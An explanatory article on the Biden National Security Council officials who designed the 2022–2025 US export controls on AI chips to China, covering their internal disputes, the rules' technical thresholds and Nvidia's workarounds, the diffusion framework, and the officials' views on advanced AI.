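# The Biden National Security Council officials behind the AI chip controls and the AI memorandum

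## The officials and their dispute over how far to restrict chips

Between 2021 and January 2025, the United States reduced China's access to the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence, and to the machines that make those chips. The policy came from the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates security policy across departments, where National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan and a handful of technology specialists worked on it from the start of Joe Biden's presidency. In October 2024, the same staff produced the first US national security memorandum on AI. They believed that compute, the processing power AI models need, would do much to determine which country led in AI, and that America and its allies controlled the supply. Officials elsewhere in the administration, especially at the Treasury, agreed that some limits were necessary but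 thought the NSC wanted too many.

Most of what the public knows about this dispute comes from two accounts. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia of the Carnegie Endowment interviewed 33 former Biden officials for *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (2026). Noah Berman and Eliot Chen of The Wire China spoke in 2025 to more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations. Both accounts rely heavily on people describing their own decisions, often anonymously, so they are better evidence of what each side argued than of who was right.

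### The people

| Official | Post under Biden | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Jake Sullivan | National security adviser, 2021–25 | Harvard Kennedy School |
| Anne Neuberger | Deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, 2021–25 | Stanford University |
| Jason Matheny | Deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, 2021–22 | President of RAND, a policy research institute |
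| Tarun Chhabra | NSC senior director for technology and national security from 2021, later White House coordinator for the same field, to 2025 | Anthropic, an AI developer |
| Ben Buchanan | NSC director for technology and national security, then White House special adviser for AI, to 2025 | Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies |
| Saif Khan | NSC director for technology and national security, then adviser at the Commerce Department | Institute for Progress, a think tank |
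| Chris McGuire | NSC technology directorate, from 2021 | Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank |

Sullivan was a foreign policy generalist who had advised Biden during the vice-presidency and served under Hillary Clinton at the State Department, according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*. He backed the chip project and set out its public doctrine, but others did the daily work. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect who brought the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State into line. One former Commerce official said his team took the existing statutes and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". McGuire and Chhabra, with the NSC's international economists, worked out where the semiconductor supply chain was narrow enough to block and which legal powers they could use. Matheny held a joint post at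 the NSC and the White House science office, overseeing technology policy at home and abroad. Khan helped design the controls, and Buchanan belonged to the same early group before he took on AI policy more broadly. Neuberger's title covered emerging technology, but she does not appear in either account of how the chip decision came about.

Some of these people now have a stake in the argument. Chhabra works for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies and lobbies for strict chip controls. He was already writing in favour of technology controls in 2020, the year before Anthropic was founded. McGuire and Khan have a milder interest, since they publicly defend a policy they helped to write.

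### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on goods with both civilian and military uses. It can restrict a product or a buyer, and it keeps a list that defines each controlled product by measurable properties. Kevin Wolf, then an assistant secretary of commerce, explained to a London conference in his *Prepared Text of Remarks* (2010) that an item that falls short of the technical threshold escapes the control. A chip designer can therefore aim just below the threshold, which makes the choice of threshold the main point of dispute.

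An exporter must apply for a licence to sell a controlled item, and officials judge the application under a stated policy. The strictest policy short of a ban is a "presumption of denial", under which they refuse unless the applicant gives an unusual reason to agree. BIS also restricts particular buyers through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence.

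The first Trump administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on that list in 2019 but was disappointed with the result. American companies kept supplying Huawei from factories abroad, arguing that goods not shipped from the US were not US exports. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the episode to The Wire China as "a humbling experience".

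In 2020 the Trump administration used a little-known provision, the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to items made anywhere in the world with American technology or tools. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading contract chipmaker, could no longer sell Huawei the chips it made in Taiwan. The legal survey *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase and Manufacture High-End Chips* emphasizes that the rule applies widely because every high-end chip has some American connection, direct or indirect.

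### Where the ideas came from

Most of the NSC group had worked out their position at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, founded it in January 2019, and Buchanan was on the founding team. Open Philanthropy, a foundation long concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, provided an initial $55 million over five years. Two further grants in 2021 added about $47 million.

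In the grant write-up, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy's staff complained that national security circles focused too much on technological superiority. They feared that a "single-minded pursuit" of it could make accidents and arms races more likely. They were paying for careful advice, but three years later CSET alumni were helping to run a policy whose stated aim was the largest possible lead.

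At CSET, the three future officials each contributed a different part of the argument. In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, Buchanan (2020) summarized machine learning systems as ones that "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". Governments can act on each of these three ingredients, but Buchanan argued that policymakers had been preoccupied with data and algorithms and had neglected compute. Algorithms spread through published papers and data is easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories.

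Khan mapped those factories and their suppliers. His *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, published by CSET in January 2021, proposed ways for America and its allies to keep and use their hold over the chain. It focused mainly on chipmaking tools, because only a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms could make the most advanced ones. Chhabra worked on the diplomatic side, co-writing *Agile Alliances* (2020), which proposed that democracies pool research and data and coordinate their defences against China's use of technology, including controls on chipmaking equipment.

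A parallel effort ran at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. Matheny was a commissioner and McGuire directed research. McGuire told The Wire China that the group saw both a chokepoint in the supply chain and proof from the Huawei case that Washington had "the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off". In its final report of March 2021, the Commission urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to deny China the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It recommended milder controls on finished AI chips, aimed at particular harmful uses. It also set a target of staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

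Sullivan's staff had instructions from the presidential transition onwards to prepare controls on chipmaking equipment. They then extended the plan to AI chips and included the foreign direct product rule so that companies in other countries could not supply the chips instead.

### The argument from compute

NSC officials assumed, in the Carnegie Endowment's paraphrase, an "exponential correlation" between computing power and what AI can do. They reasoned that small measures near "the start of the scaling curve" would have large effects later, so speed was essential. Published research at the time supported a more modest relationship. OpenAI's 2020 study of language models found that a model's prediction error fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so that ten times the compute cut the error by roughly 11 per cent. This was interesting to a government because models improved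 predictably with more compute over many orders of magnitude.

An early limit on compute has a growing effect only if it slows the rate of growth. Suppose American laboratories quadruple their compute every year while controls hold Chinese laboratories to doubling theirs. If both start with the same amount, the Americans have twice as much after one year and 32 times as much after five. But if the controls halve China's stock of chips once and growth then resumes at the American pace, the gap stays at a factor of two. The NSC's case depended on slowing China's growth, which required rules that kept up with the technology.

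The argument also concerned older chips. Export policy had long aimed to keep rivals a couple of generations behind. This makes sense for jet engines, since two old engines can't replace a new one, but several old chips together can match a new one, at least for training AI. If each generation doubles a chip's speed, a buyer two generations behind needs four old chips in place of one new one, along with more electricity and wiring. A firm watching its costs might give up, but the officials expected the Chinese state to pay for the extra chips and power.

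Sullivan announced the change on 16 September 2022, in his *Remarks at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit*. The project was the successor to the AI Commission, whose two-generation target he now set aside. He said the old "sliding scale" did not suit the present strategic environment, and that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational fields, including the most advanced processors and memory. He also said that sanctions had forced Russia's army to use chips from dishwashers, which he took as evidence that export controls could wear down an adversary's strength over time as well as deny it particular items.

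Wolf, who had left government by then, called the speech "transformational" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. According to the critics in CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), Washington had until then withheld a technology when it was likely to serve a military purpose or when the sale would erode an American advantage. The speech's goal of an advantage "as large as possible" sets no point at which the advantage is big enough.

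### "Small yard, high fence"

The doctrine that was supposed to limit the controls dates back to at least April 2010, when the Obama White House spoke of building "high walls around a smaller yard", a phrase quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Export Control Policy as a Guide to Secrecy Reform*. Defense Secretary Robert Gates's version was a "higher fence around a smaller yard", which Wolf quoted in London that November. Gates wanted to loosen export controls. The government was reviewing tens of thousands of licence applications for exports to its own allies and approving well over 95 per cent of them. Some were for latches and lug nuts for aircraft it had already agreed to sell.

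Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, brought the phrase into the debate about China. Testifying to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in May 2019, she credited Gates and recommended a "small yard, high fence" as the alternative to blanket bans. She proposed three tests for restricting a technology: it should be essential to military systems, few people outside America and like-minded countries should know how to make it, and the United States should be truly ahead in it. She warned against stretching "essential" to cover things an army merely could use. AI chips easily pass the second and third tests, but it is doubtful that they pass the first, since the same processor can serve a weapons laboratory or a shopping website.

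Sullivan adopted the slogan "small yard, high fence" on 12 October 2022, five days after the first controls, in his *Remarks on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy*. He said that think tanks had discussed the idea for years and that "We are now implementing it." Chokepoints for foundational technologies, he said, had to be inside the yard. Biden had asked for the same restraint in private, telling staff to "use a scalpel". But four people with knowledge of his instructions told The Wire China that he said "Go for the jugular" about technological competition with China more broadly.

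A former senior official complained to the Carnegie Endowment that the slogan meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration". The complaint is fair, because advanced chips are a small part of the yard if it is measured by the number of technologies in it, but an enormous part if it is measured by the trade it affects. The compute argument also made the boundary unstable, because previously permitted chips became a concern whenever a buyer could collect enough of them. Sullivan still held to the slogan near the end of the administration. "The yard is small, and we're not looking to expand it needlessly," he said in an October 2024 speech, which Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported alongside calls from lawmakers for tighter rules.

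### The case for keeping China dependent

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, led the opposition inside the government. They distrusted Beijing, which had a record of stealing intellectual property and breaking its word, but they doubted that denying it chips would achieve much. They thought China had the money and determination to catch up, and that a ban would only make it build its own chip industry sooner. China would then be about as capable as before and no longer need anything from the United States. If China ran its AI on American hardware, Washington could use the threat of cutting off the supply as leverage in future negotiations over AI, but it would lose that leverage once it actually cut off the chips.

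The chip companies also argued that losing sales in China would eventually shrink the American technical lead. Leading American semiconductor firms earned large profits there and spent much of them on research, as Sacks had told Congress in 2019. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, adds that the lost customers went to a competitor. Its spokesperson told The Wire China in 2025 that the controls had "enriched Huawei, without a single benefit in return".

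Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department had to write the rules, shared much of the Treasury's outlook. She argued for more generous thresholds and said in December 2024 that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand." But she also supported other tightening measures and pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments hard to match American restrictions.

NSC officials answered that Xi Jinping was already replacing American technology as fast as he could, so China's dependence on it gave the United States less and less leverage, and in the meantime the Chinese military would be training models on American chips. Research from CSET and the Commission suggested that China would find it very hard to build its own advanced chipmaking machines, whose design and parts relied on American technology. The officials also argued that global demand for advanced chips exceeded supply, so the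 companies could sell to other customers the chips that China could not buy.

The last of these points proved correct, at least for Nvidia. According to The Wire China, the company's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent. These figures imply that total revenue grew more than fourfold.

The other two answers conflict. If China could not build the tools, it would have stayed dependent, and the Treasury's leverage would have lasted. If China was going to free itself anyway, restrictions would delay it for less time. The NSC position was still coherent because its officials thought a few years of restricted compute, while AI was improving fastest, were worth more than leverage Washington might never use. The Treasury thought the leverage was worth more. Neither side could prove its case in 2022, and the evidence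 since then needs to be considered separately.

The two accounts disagree about the toolmakers. Chivvis and Hsia describe equipment manufacturers as generally more supportive of the controls because they had less business in China. Berman and Chen found that the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, hired a well-connected lobbyist and sent many letters to Congress and the agencies. The second account is more convincing because it names firms and methods. One person familiar with the talks thought the toolmakers had been cleverer than Nvidia, cooperating enough to persuade officials that narrow rules would do while they kept selling. A former Commerce official recalled that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn".

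### From strategy paper to rule

By the summer of 2021, the NSC's technology staff had set out their approach in an internal paper, and the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting of the NSC, had approved it. A first plan for the controls was ready late that year. At a Christmas party, as Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Two months later, Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia, the first country-wide use of a measure designed for China.

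The administration waited until October 2022 to restrict chip exports to China. The Pentagon and the State and Energy departments sided with the NSC, while the Treasury, Commerce and the US Trade Representative wanted looser controls. Industry lobbied so hard that one NSC official called it a "scorched-earth campaign". Biden sided with the NSC, concluding that it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. The Wire China dates his approval to early 2022, while the Carnegie Endowment describes a debate that delayed the final decision for months more. Both can be true if he settled the principle early and left the departments to argue over details. The opponents did win a more cautious rollout, with controls that officials would revise every year.

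Talks that year with Japan and the Netherlands, whose toolmakers could undercut an American ban, were going slowly, which gave officials a reason to wait. But Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

On 2 August Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China fired missiles into the waters around the island and sent almost two hundred aircraft into its air defence zone within about a week. The visit "enabled us to pull the trigger", one official told the Carnegie Endowment. Another told The Wire China that the controls were not a response to the exercises, which had only "clarified" the need for speed. The plan was months old and the president had probably already approved it, so the crisis can explain little beyond the timing. One of the better reasons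 for delay had been the risk of harming relations with Beijing, but by then that harm had largely been done.

On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. It issued the full rule on 7 October, without the Dutch or the Japanese. The rule covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools. "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it," said Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, who called going alone a "down payment" that would show the allies America was willing to bear costs itself.

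## What the chip rules restricted, from October 2022 to January 2025

BIS issued four main sets of chip controls under Biden. The first applied to China alone and the last to almost every country. Most of the changes in between targeted workarounds that chip designers or buyers had found for the previous rule.

### October 2022: chips, supercomputers and factories

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. One was a processing score of 4,800 or more. The score is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Many AI chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the multiplication gives both speeds the same score. For example, 600 trillion operations per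 second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800.

The other condition was that the chip could exchange data with other processors at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Companies train large models by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results, so a slow link wastes some of their speed. BIS reviewed most license applications with a presumption of denial. It also used the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made outside the United States.

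A separate control covered supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems that can reach at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. An exporter who knew that a chip was going into such a machine in China could need a licence even if the chip was too weak to need one otherwise. BIS also extended its controls to more of the foreign-made goods bought by 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

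For chipmaking, BIS listed some tools by type, but it mainly restricted supplies according to the factory they were going to. Any item under US jurisdiction needed a licence if the exporter knew that it would help develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory making one of these:

- logic chips, which do the computing, at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, or with three-dimensional transistors;
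- NAND flash memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the circuits are packed) of 18 nanometres or less.

Exporters needed a licence for most chipmaking equipment even if they did not know what the factory made. BIS said it would review applications case by case for factories in China whose owners were based in the United States or a friendly country, and would presume denial for Chinese-owned factories.

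Because American equipment was only part of the supply, BIS also required "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and American companies) to get a licence before shipping or servicing foreign equipment for the same advanced factories. It relied on a legal power to stop Americans from supporting weapons of mass destruction. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it harder to tell which items were meant for weapons programmes, so it required the licence even when the American involved could not determine the precise use. With the same reasoning, BIS could apply a rule about nuclear weapons, missiles and surveillance to Chinese companies with ordinary commercial customers.

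A member of the public warned BIS that Beijing might pay engineers to give up their American citizenship and keep working. BIS replied that it had no authority over immigration, and advised anyone considering this not to assume that they could come back.

### The Netherlands and Japan

The rule could not stop Dutch and Japanese companies from sending their own staff and machines to the same factories. ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan compete with American toolmakers. By acting alone, the United States had taken sales away from its own companies without being sure that China couldn't buy the equipment elsewhere.

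The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 after talks in Washington, but did not publish its terms. Japan then added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list, effective 23 July. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print circuits through a film of water, and some equipment for depositing thin layers of material. The Dutch had kept ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019.

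The allies' rules arrived after the American one, one by more than nine months and the other by almost eleven. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies that had wanted more notice that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile parts. By that reasoning, the allies' timetable gave China a longer opportunity than the delay BIS had rejected.

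The allied rules were also narrower. Japan and the Netherlands controlled lists of machines, while the United States controlled nearly anything going to an advanced factory. Neither ally had an equivalent of the American ban on personal support, so Dutch and Japanese engineers could keep maintaining many machines that their American competitors could not. In October 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over some older ASML immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories if they had any American content. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines in September 2024, which brought the Dutch and American lists closer together, but servicing remained in dispute.

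### Investment

Biden applied a similar concern about expertise to investors in executive order 14105, which he signed on 9 August 2023. It directed the Treasury to ban some American investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum computing and AI companies, and to require notice of others. Officials were less worried about the money, which China already had plenty of, than about benefits that came with it, such as management advice, contacts, help with recruiting, and a reputation that attracted other backers. The Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025, less than three weeks before Biden left office. Trump kept them, and in December 2025 Congress put an expanded version of the programme into the annual defence act, which gave it a firmer legal basis than the other measures described here. The act gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations.

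### October 2023: a new test for chips

Nvidia took about a month to get around the 2022 chip test. Its A100 met both conditions, because it runs at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its link carried exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, with a link of 400 gigabytes per second and otherwise almost the same specifications, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The A800 had the same score, based on the speeds in Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, but it needed no licence because its link was too slow to meet the second condition.

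Nvidia did the same with the more powerful H100, producing the H800. Lenovo Press lists the plug-in card version at 1,513 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, again with a 400-gigabyte link. That speed includes the gain from skipping over zeros, which the rule doesn't count. Halving the figure to remove that gain and multiplying by 16 gives a score of about 12,100. China could legally buy a chip with two and a half times the score limit because the chip's link was slow.

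BIS concluded that such chips offered nearly the same capability for training AI models as the ones it had banned. On 17 October 2023 it dropped the link condition and gave the processing score a formal name, total processing performance. The definition is:

total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The result is essentially the old score, defined more clearly.

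Any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a full licence, whatever the speed of its link to other chips, which was enough to catch the A800 and H800. To stop buyers from simply ordering more chips that each scored a little less, BIS also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuits in square millimetres. A data-centre chip scoring as little as 1,600 needed a full licence if its density was 5.92 or more. If a designer cut an H100 card's processor into four, each quarter would score about 3,000, under the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be about 15. CSET pointed out that a plain threshold of 1,600 would also have caught discontinued chips and gaming chips that the government did not want to control.

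Below the full licence came a lighter requirement, under which an exporter had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping to China and wait for any objection. It applied to data-centre chips in two bands:

- a score from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- a score of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Gaming chips needed the notice only if they scored 4,800 or more, as Nvidia's RTX 4090 did.

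Nvidia responded with the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 2,368, just below the lower band's threshold of 2,400. Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100 but disabled many of its cores. Disabled circuits still count towards the area, so the density fell to 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have required notice. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) also gives the density as 2.9.

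| Chip | Processing score | Link, gigabytes per second | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free to sell | Licence |
| H100 card | 12,104 | 600 | 14.9 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 card | 12,104 | 400 | 14.9 | Free to sell | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

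The densities in the table use areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the other three. The H20 came out after the 2022 rule had been replaced, but that rule would have allowed it too.

The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training. It would take almost seven of them to match the raw speed of the fastest H100. But the rule limited chips by their arithmetic speed, and a chip running a finished model often spends more time fetching data from memory than doing arithmetic. The H20 could read four terabytes per second from its memory, about a fifth more than the H100. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, calculated that it would run language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100. Samples were ready within weeks of the new rule. The rule stopped China from legally buying a chip close to the H100 for training,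 as BIS intended, but left sales of chips for running models largely unrestricted.

The second half of the 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. BIS had learned that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. In CSET's example, BIS would probably refuse a licence to sell an H100 in Saudi Arabia to a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but approve one for the French company OVHcloud. But the rule did not stop Alibaba from renting time on OVHcloud's chips, and CSET expected this to be one of the next problems officials took up.

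### December 2024: memory and more tools

In December 2024, BIS began requiring a licence for high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese companies that designed their own AI processors still needed to buy these stacks, and most of the world's supply came from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The requirement applied to foreign-made stacks too, with an exception that the law firm Thompson Hine describes as covering some sales to American and allied companies operating in China. It covered memory sold separately but not memory already packaged inside a permitted processor, so the H20 could still be sold in China with 96 gigabytes of it.

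BIS also placed controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). For 16 listed organisations, BIS extended its controls to a wider range of foreign-made goods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created new versions of the foreign direct product rule. They could cover a chipmaking machine built abroad if it contained a chip made with American technology, as almost every modern machine does. But BIS exempted shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and some thirty other countries that it trusted to run their own controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not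 exempt. The administration avoided a confrontation with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies mattered most, but still depended on them to close the remaining gaps.

### The diffusion framework

The last rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, came out on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration. BIS's earlier rules had targeted sales that might help China. This one required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains, and granted exceptions according to the destination.

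The diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from the first tier could buy chips with few restrictions. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 allies and partners in that tier, including Britain, Japan, France and South Korea. The second tier had about 120 countries, including several American allies such as Poland and Israel, and faced a cap on the total they could buy. The third tier, made up of China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes, could buy none.

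BIS set each middle-tier country's cap at 790 million points of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. The fastest H100 scores 15,824, so the cap came to about 50,000 H100s over three years. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap. A company could buy up to 26.9 million points a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's allowance. Universities, hospitals and most ordinary businesses would never have reached that annual limit.

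For comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 H100s at a single site in Memphis in 2024. But 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could still perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, and almost no model had taken that many operations to train by then. The caps would therefore have left a middle-tier country able to train a very large model by the standards of early 2025. They would have become restrictive over the following two or three years, as the leading companies moved to much larger data centres.

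Companies that wanted to build on a larger scale could apply for approval as trusted data-centre operators. Those based in the United States or another first-tier country could get a single approval for sites around the world. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in first-tier countries, including the United States, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Companies based in middle-tier countries could seek approval for one country at a time, with a limit that rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Both types of operator had to meet requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and staff.

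The framework also placed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. BIS required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including some trained abroad on American chips. It exempted weights that the developer had published, because anyone could already get them.

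Officials gave two main reasons for a system this broad. First, each time they had restricted sales to China, buyers had found routes through other countries, and a limit on the total would make large shipments or rentals harder to hide. Second, officials did not want the most powerful training sites to end up where the United States had little say over who used them or how well they protected the models. Gulf states in particular could offer such sites cheap energy and a great deal of capital. The rules for trusted operators served this second aim most directly, because they let American companies expand abroad only if they kept most of their capacity in the United States and allied countries.

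Nvidia attacked the framework on the day it came out, arguing that it would weaken American leadership and send customers elsewhere. David Sacks, the investor whom Trump appointed as his adviser on AI, argued more broadly that the United States would win by having the world build on its technology, and that countries told to wait for a quota would turn to Chinese suppliers. For now, Chinese companies could not make enough advanced chips for their own market, let alone for export. His argument was more persuasive about the long term and about diplomacy. The framework treated some governments on good terms with Washington as less trusted than their neighbours, even within the European Union, and a country planning ten years of construction would have had good reason to look for a second supplier.

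Sullivan has since argued that he too wanted to sell American chips abroad, with security conditions and limits on quantity. His position is closer to Sacks's than the argument over the framework suggested, because both expected foreign countries to run AI on American hardware. They disagreed about whether Washington should cap the amount, and whether to do so through one published rule or separate deals.

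The Trump administration chose to negotiate separate deals with countries instead of keeping the framework. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had given companies 120 days to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement staff to ignore the requirements in the meantime and said it would write a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Trump was in Riyadh that day, at the start of a Gulf tour on which his officials negotiated chip sales with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

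## What the officials believed about advanced AI, and the memorandum they wrote

The diffusion framework made sense only if the largest data centres would soon be running AI far more powerful than anything available in January 2025. Sullivan and his staff thought this likely enough to plan for. They differed over how likely it was, and they have since given different accounts of how much this prospect influenced the chip controls.

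### How soon, and how dangerous

In August 2025 Sullivan told the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* that transformative AI might arrive within a couple of years, and that he had treated this as a planning assumption in office. He would not call its arrival inevitable by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very capable people had given him conflicting forecasts. After leaving government he read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes explosive, and called people to ask how realistic it was. Some technologists thought it entirely credible, while others were more doubtful.

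Sullivan sorted the risks and opportunities into security, economic, social and existential groups. He concentrated on the first three, which include cyberattacks, biological weapons, lost jobs and misinformation. He called the fourth group, which includes the possibility that people lose control of a superintelligent system, "too imponderable at the moment", but said he took it seriously. He expected work on the nearer problems to leave governments better prepared for the existential ones. The host, Nathan Labenz, objected that this depends on having enough time. Sullivan replied that he would start with the concrete problems even if the 2027 scenario were correct.

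He had sounded more alarmed in his last days in office. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that failure could mean the spread of extremely lethal weapons, mass job losses and "an avalanche of misinformation", but said he was not "an AI doomer".

Chhabra was more confident about the timing. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, from September 2025, he said he expected transformative capabilities within three years. He advised listeners to discount that forecast, but argued that even a 60 or 70 per cent chance should change national strategy. By then he was speaking for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in such forecasts.

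Buchanan disliked the term AGI but expected systems that fit the term within a few years, probably during Trump's second term. In a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he described the Biden team's work as "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after they had left. Late that year, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said he would never advise a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence, or to give up first place in AI. He argued that a lead in compute only gives a country time, and that a government that wastes the time gets "zero points". His example was the tank, which Britain and France invented and Germany used more effectively in 1940.

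Neuberger wrote about nearer-term uses of AI. In "Spy vs. AI", a January 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, she urged intelligence agencies to adopt language models quickly to help translate and sift the material they collect.

### How far AGI drove the chip controls

In October 2022 the administration justified the controls by citing weapons. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that officials had talked about nuclear weapons and codebreaking, that everything they said was true, and that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies".

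Chhabra was more candid, telling ChinaTalk that the development of language models had been "a big focus" in 2022, and that nuclear modelling and weapons design were just the easiest uses for people to understand. He said Chinese weapons designers did use such chips, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. If he is right, the public argument about weapons could not by itself justify closing a whole national market, because a weapons laboratory needs only a few chips and smugglers can supply them.

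Other former officials emphasized different reasons. Estevez, who ran BIS, explains the controls in military terms in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, saying he expected AI to drive future military operations. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that the "original impetus" was to avoid handing a rival something it could use against the United States, and that language models later changed his view of which technologies belonged inside the small yard. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire recalled in 2026 that the group had bet on AI improving rapidly with more compute. Some colleagues were certain it would, while McGuire thought it a strong possibility and believed the controls would be worthwhile either way. He said the group never based its case on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves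 itself so fast that the first country to get there wins outright.

These are recollections, and because ChatGPT came out a month after the controls, the speakers have had reason to remember themselves as far-sighted. Gregory Allen asked Buchanan about this directly in December 2024, in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Allen noted that a regulation must state the reasons the law requires but need not state every reason behind it. Buchanan said he had long been convinced that frontier AI mattered for national security, but he would not speak for his colleagues.

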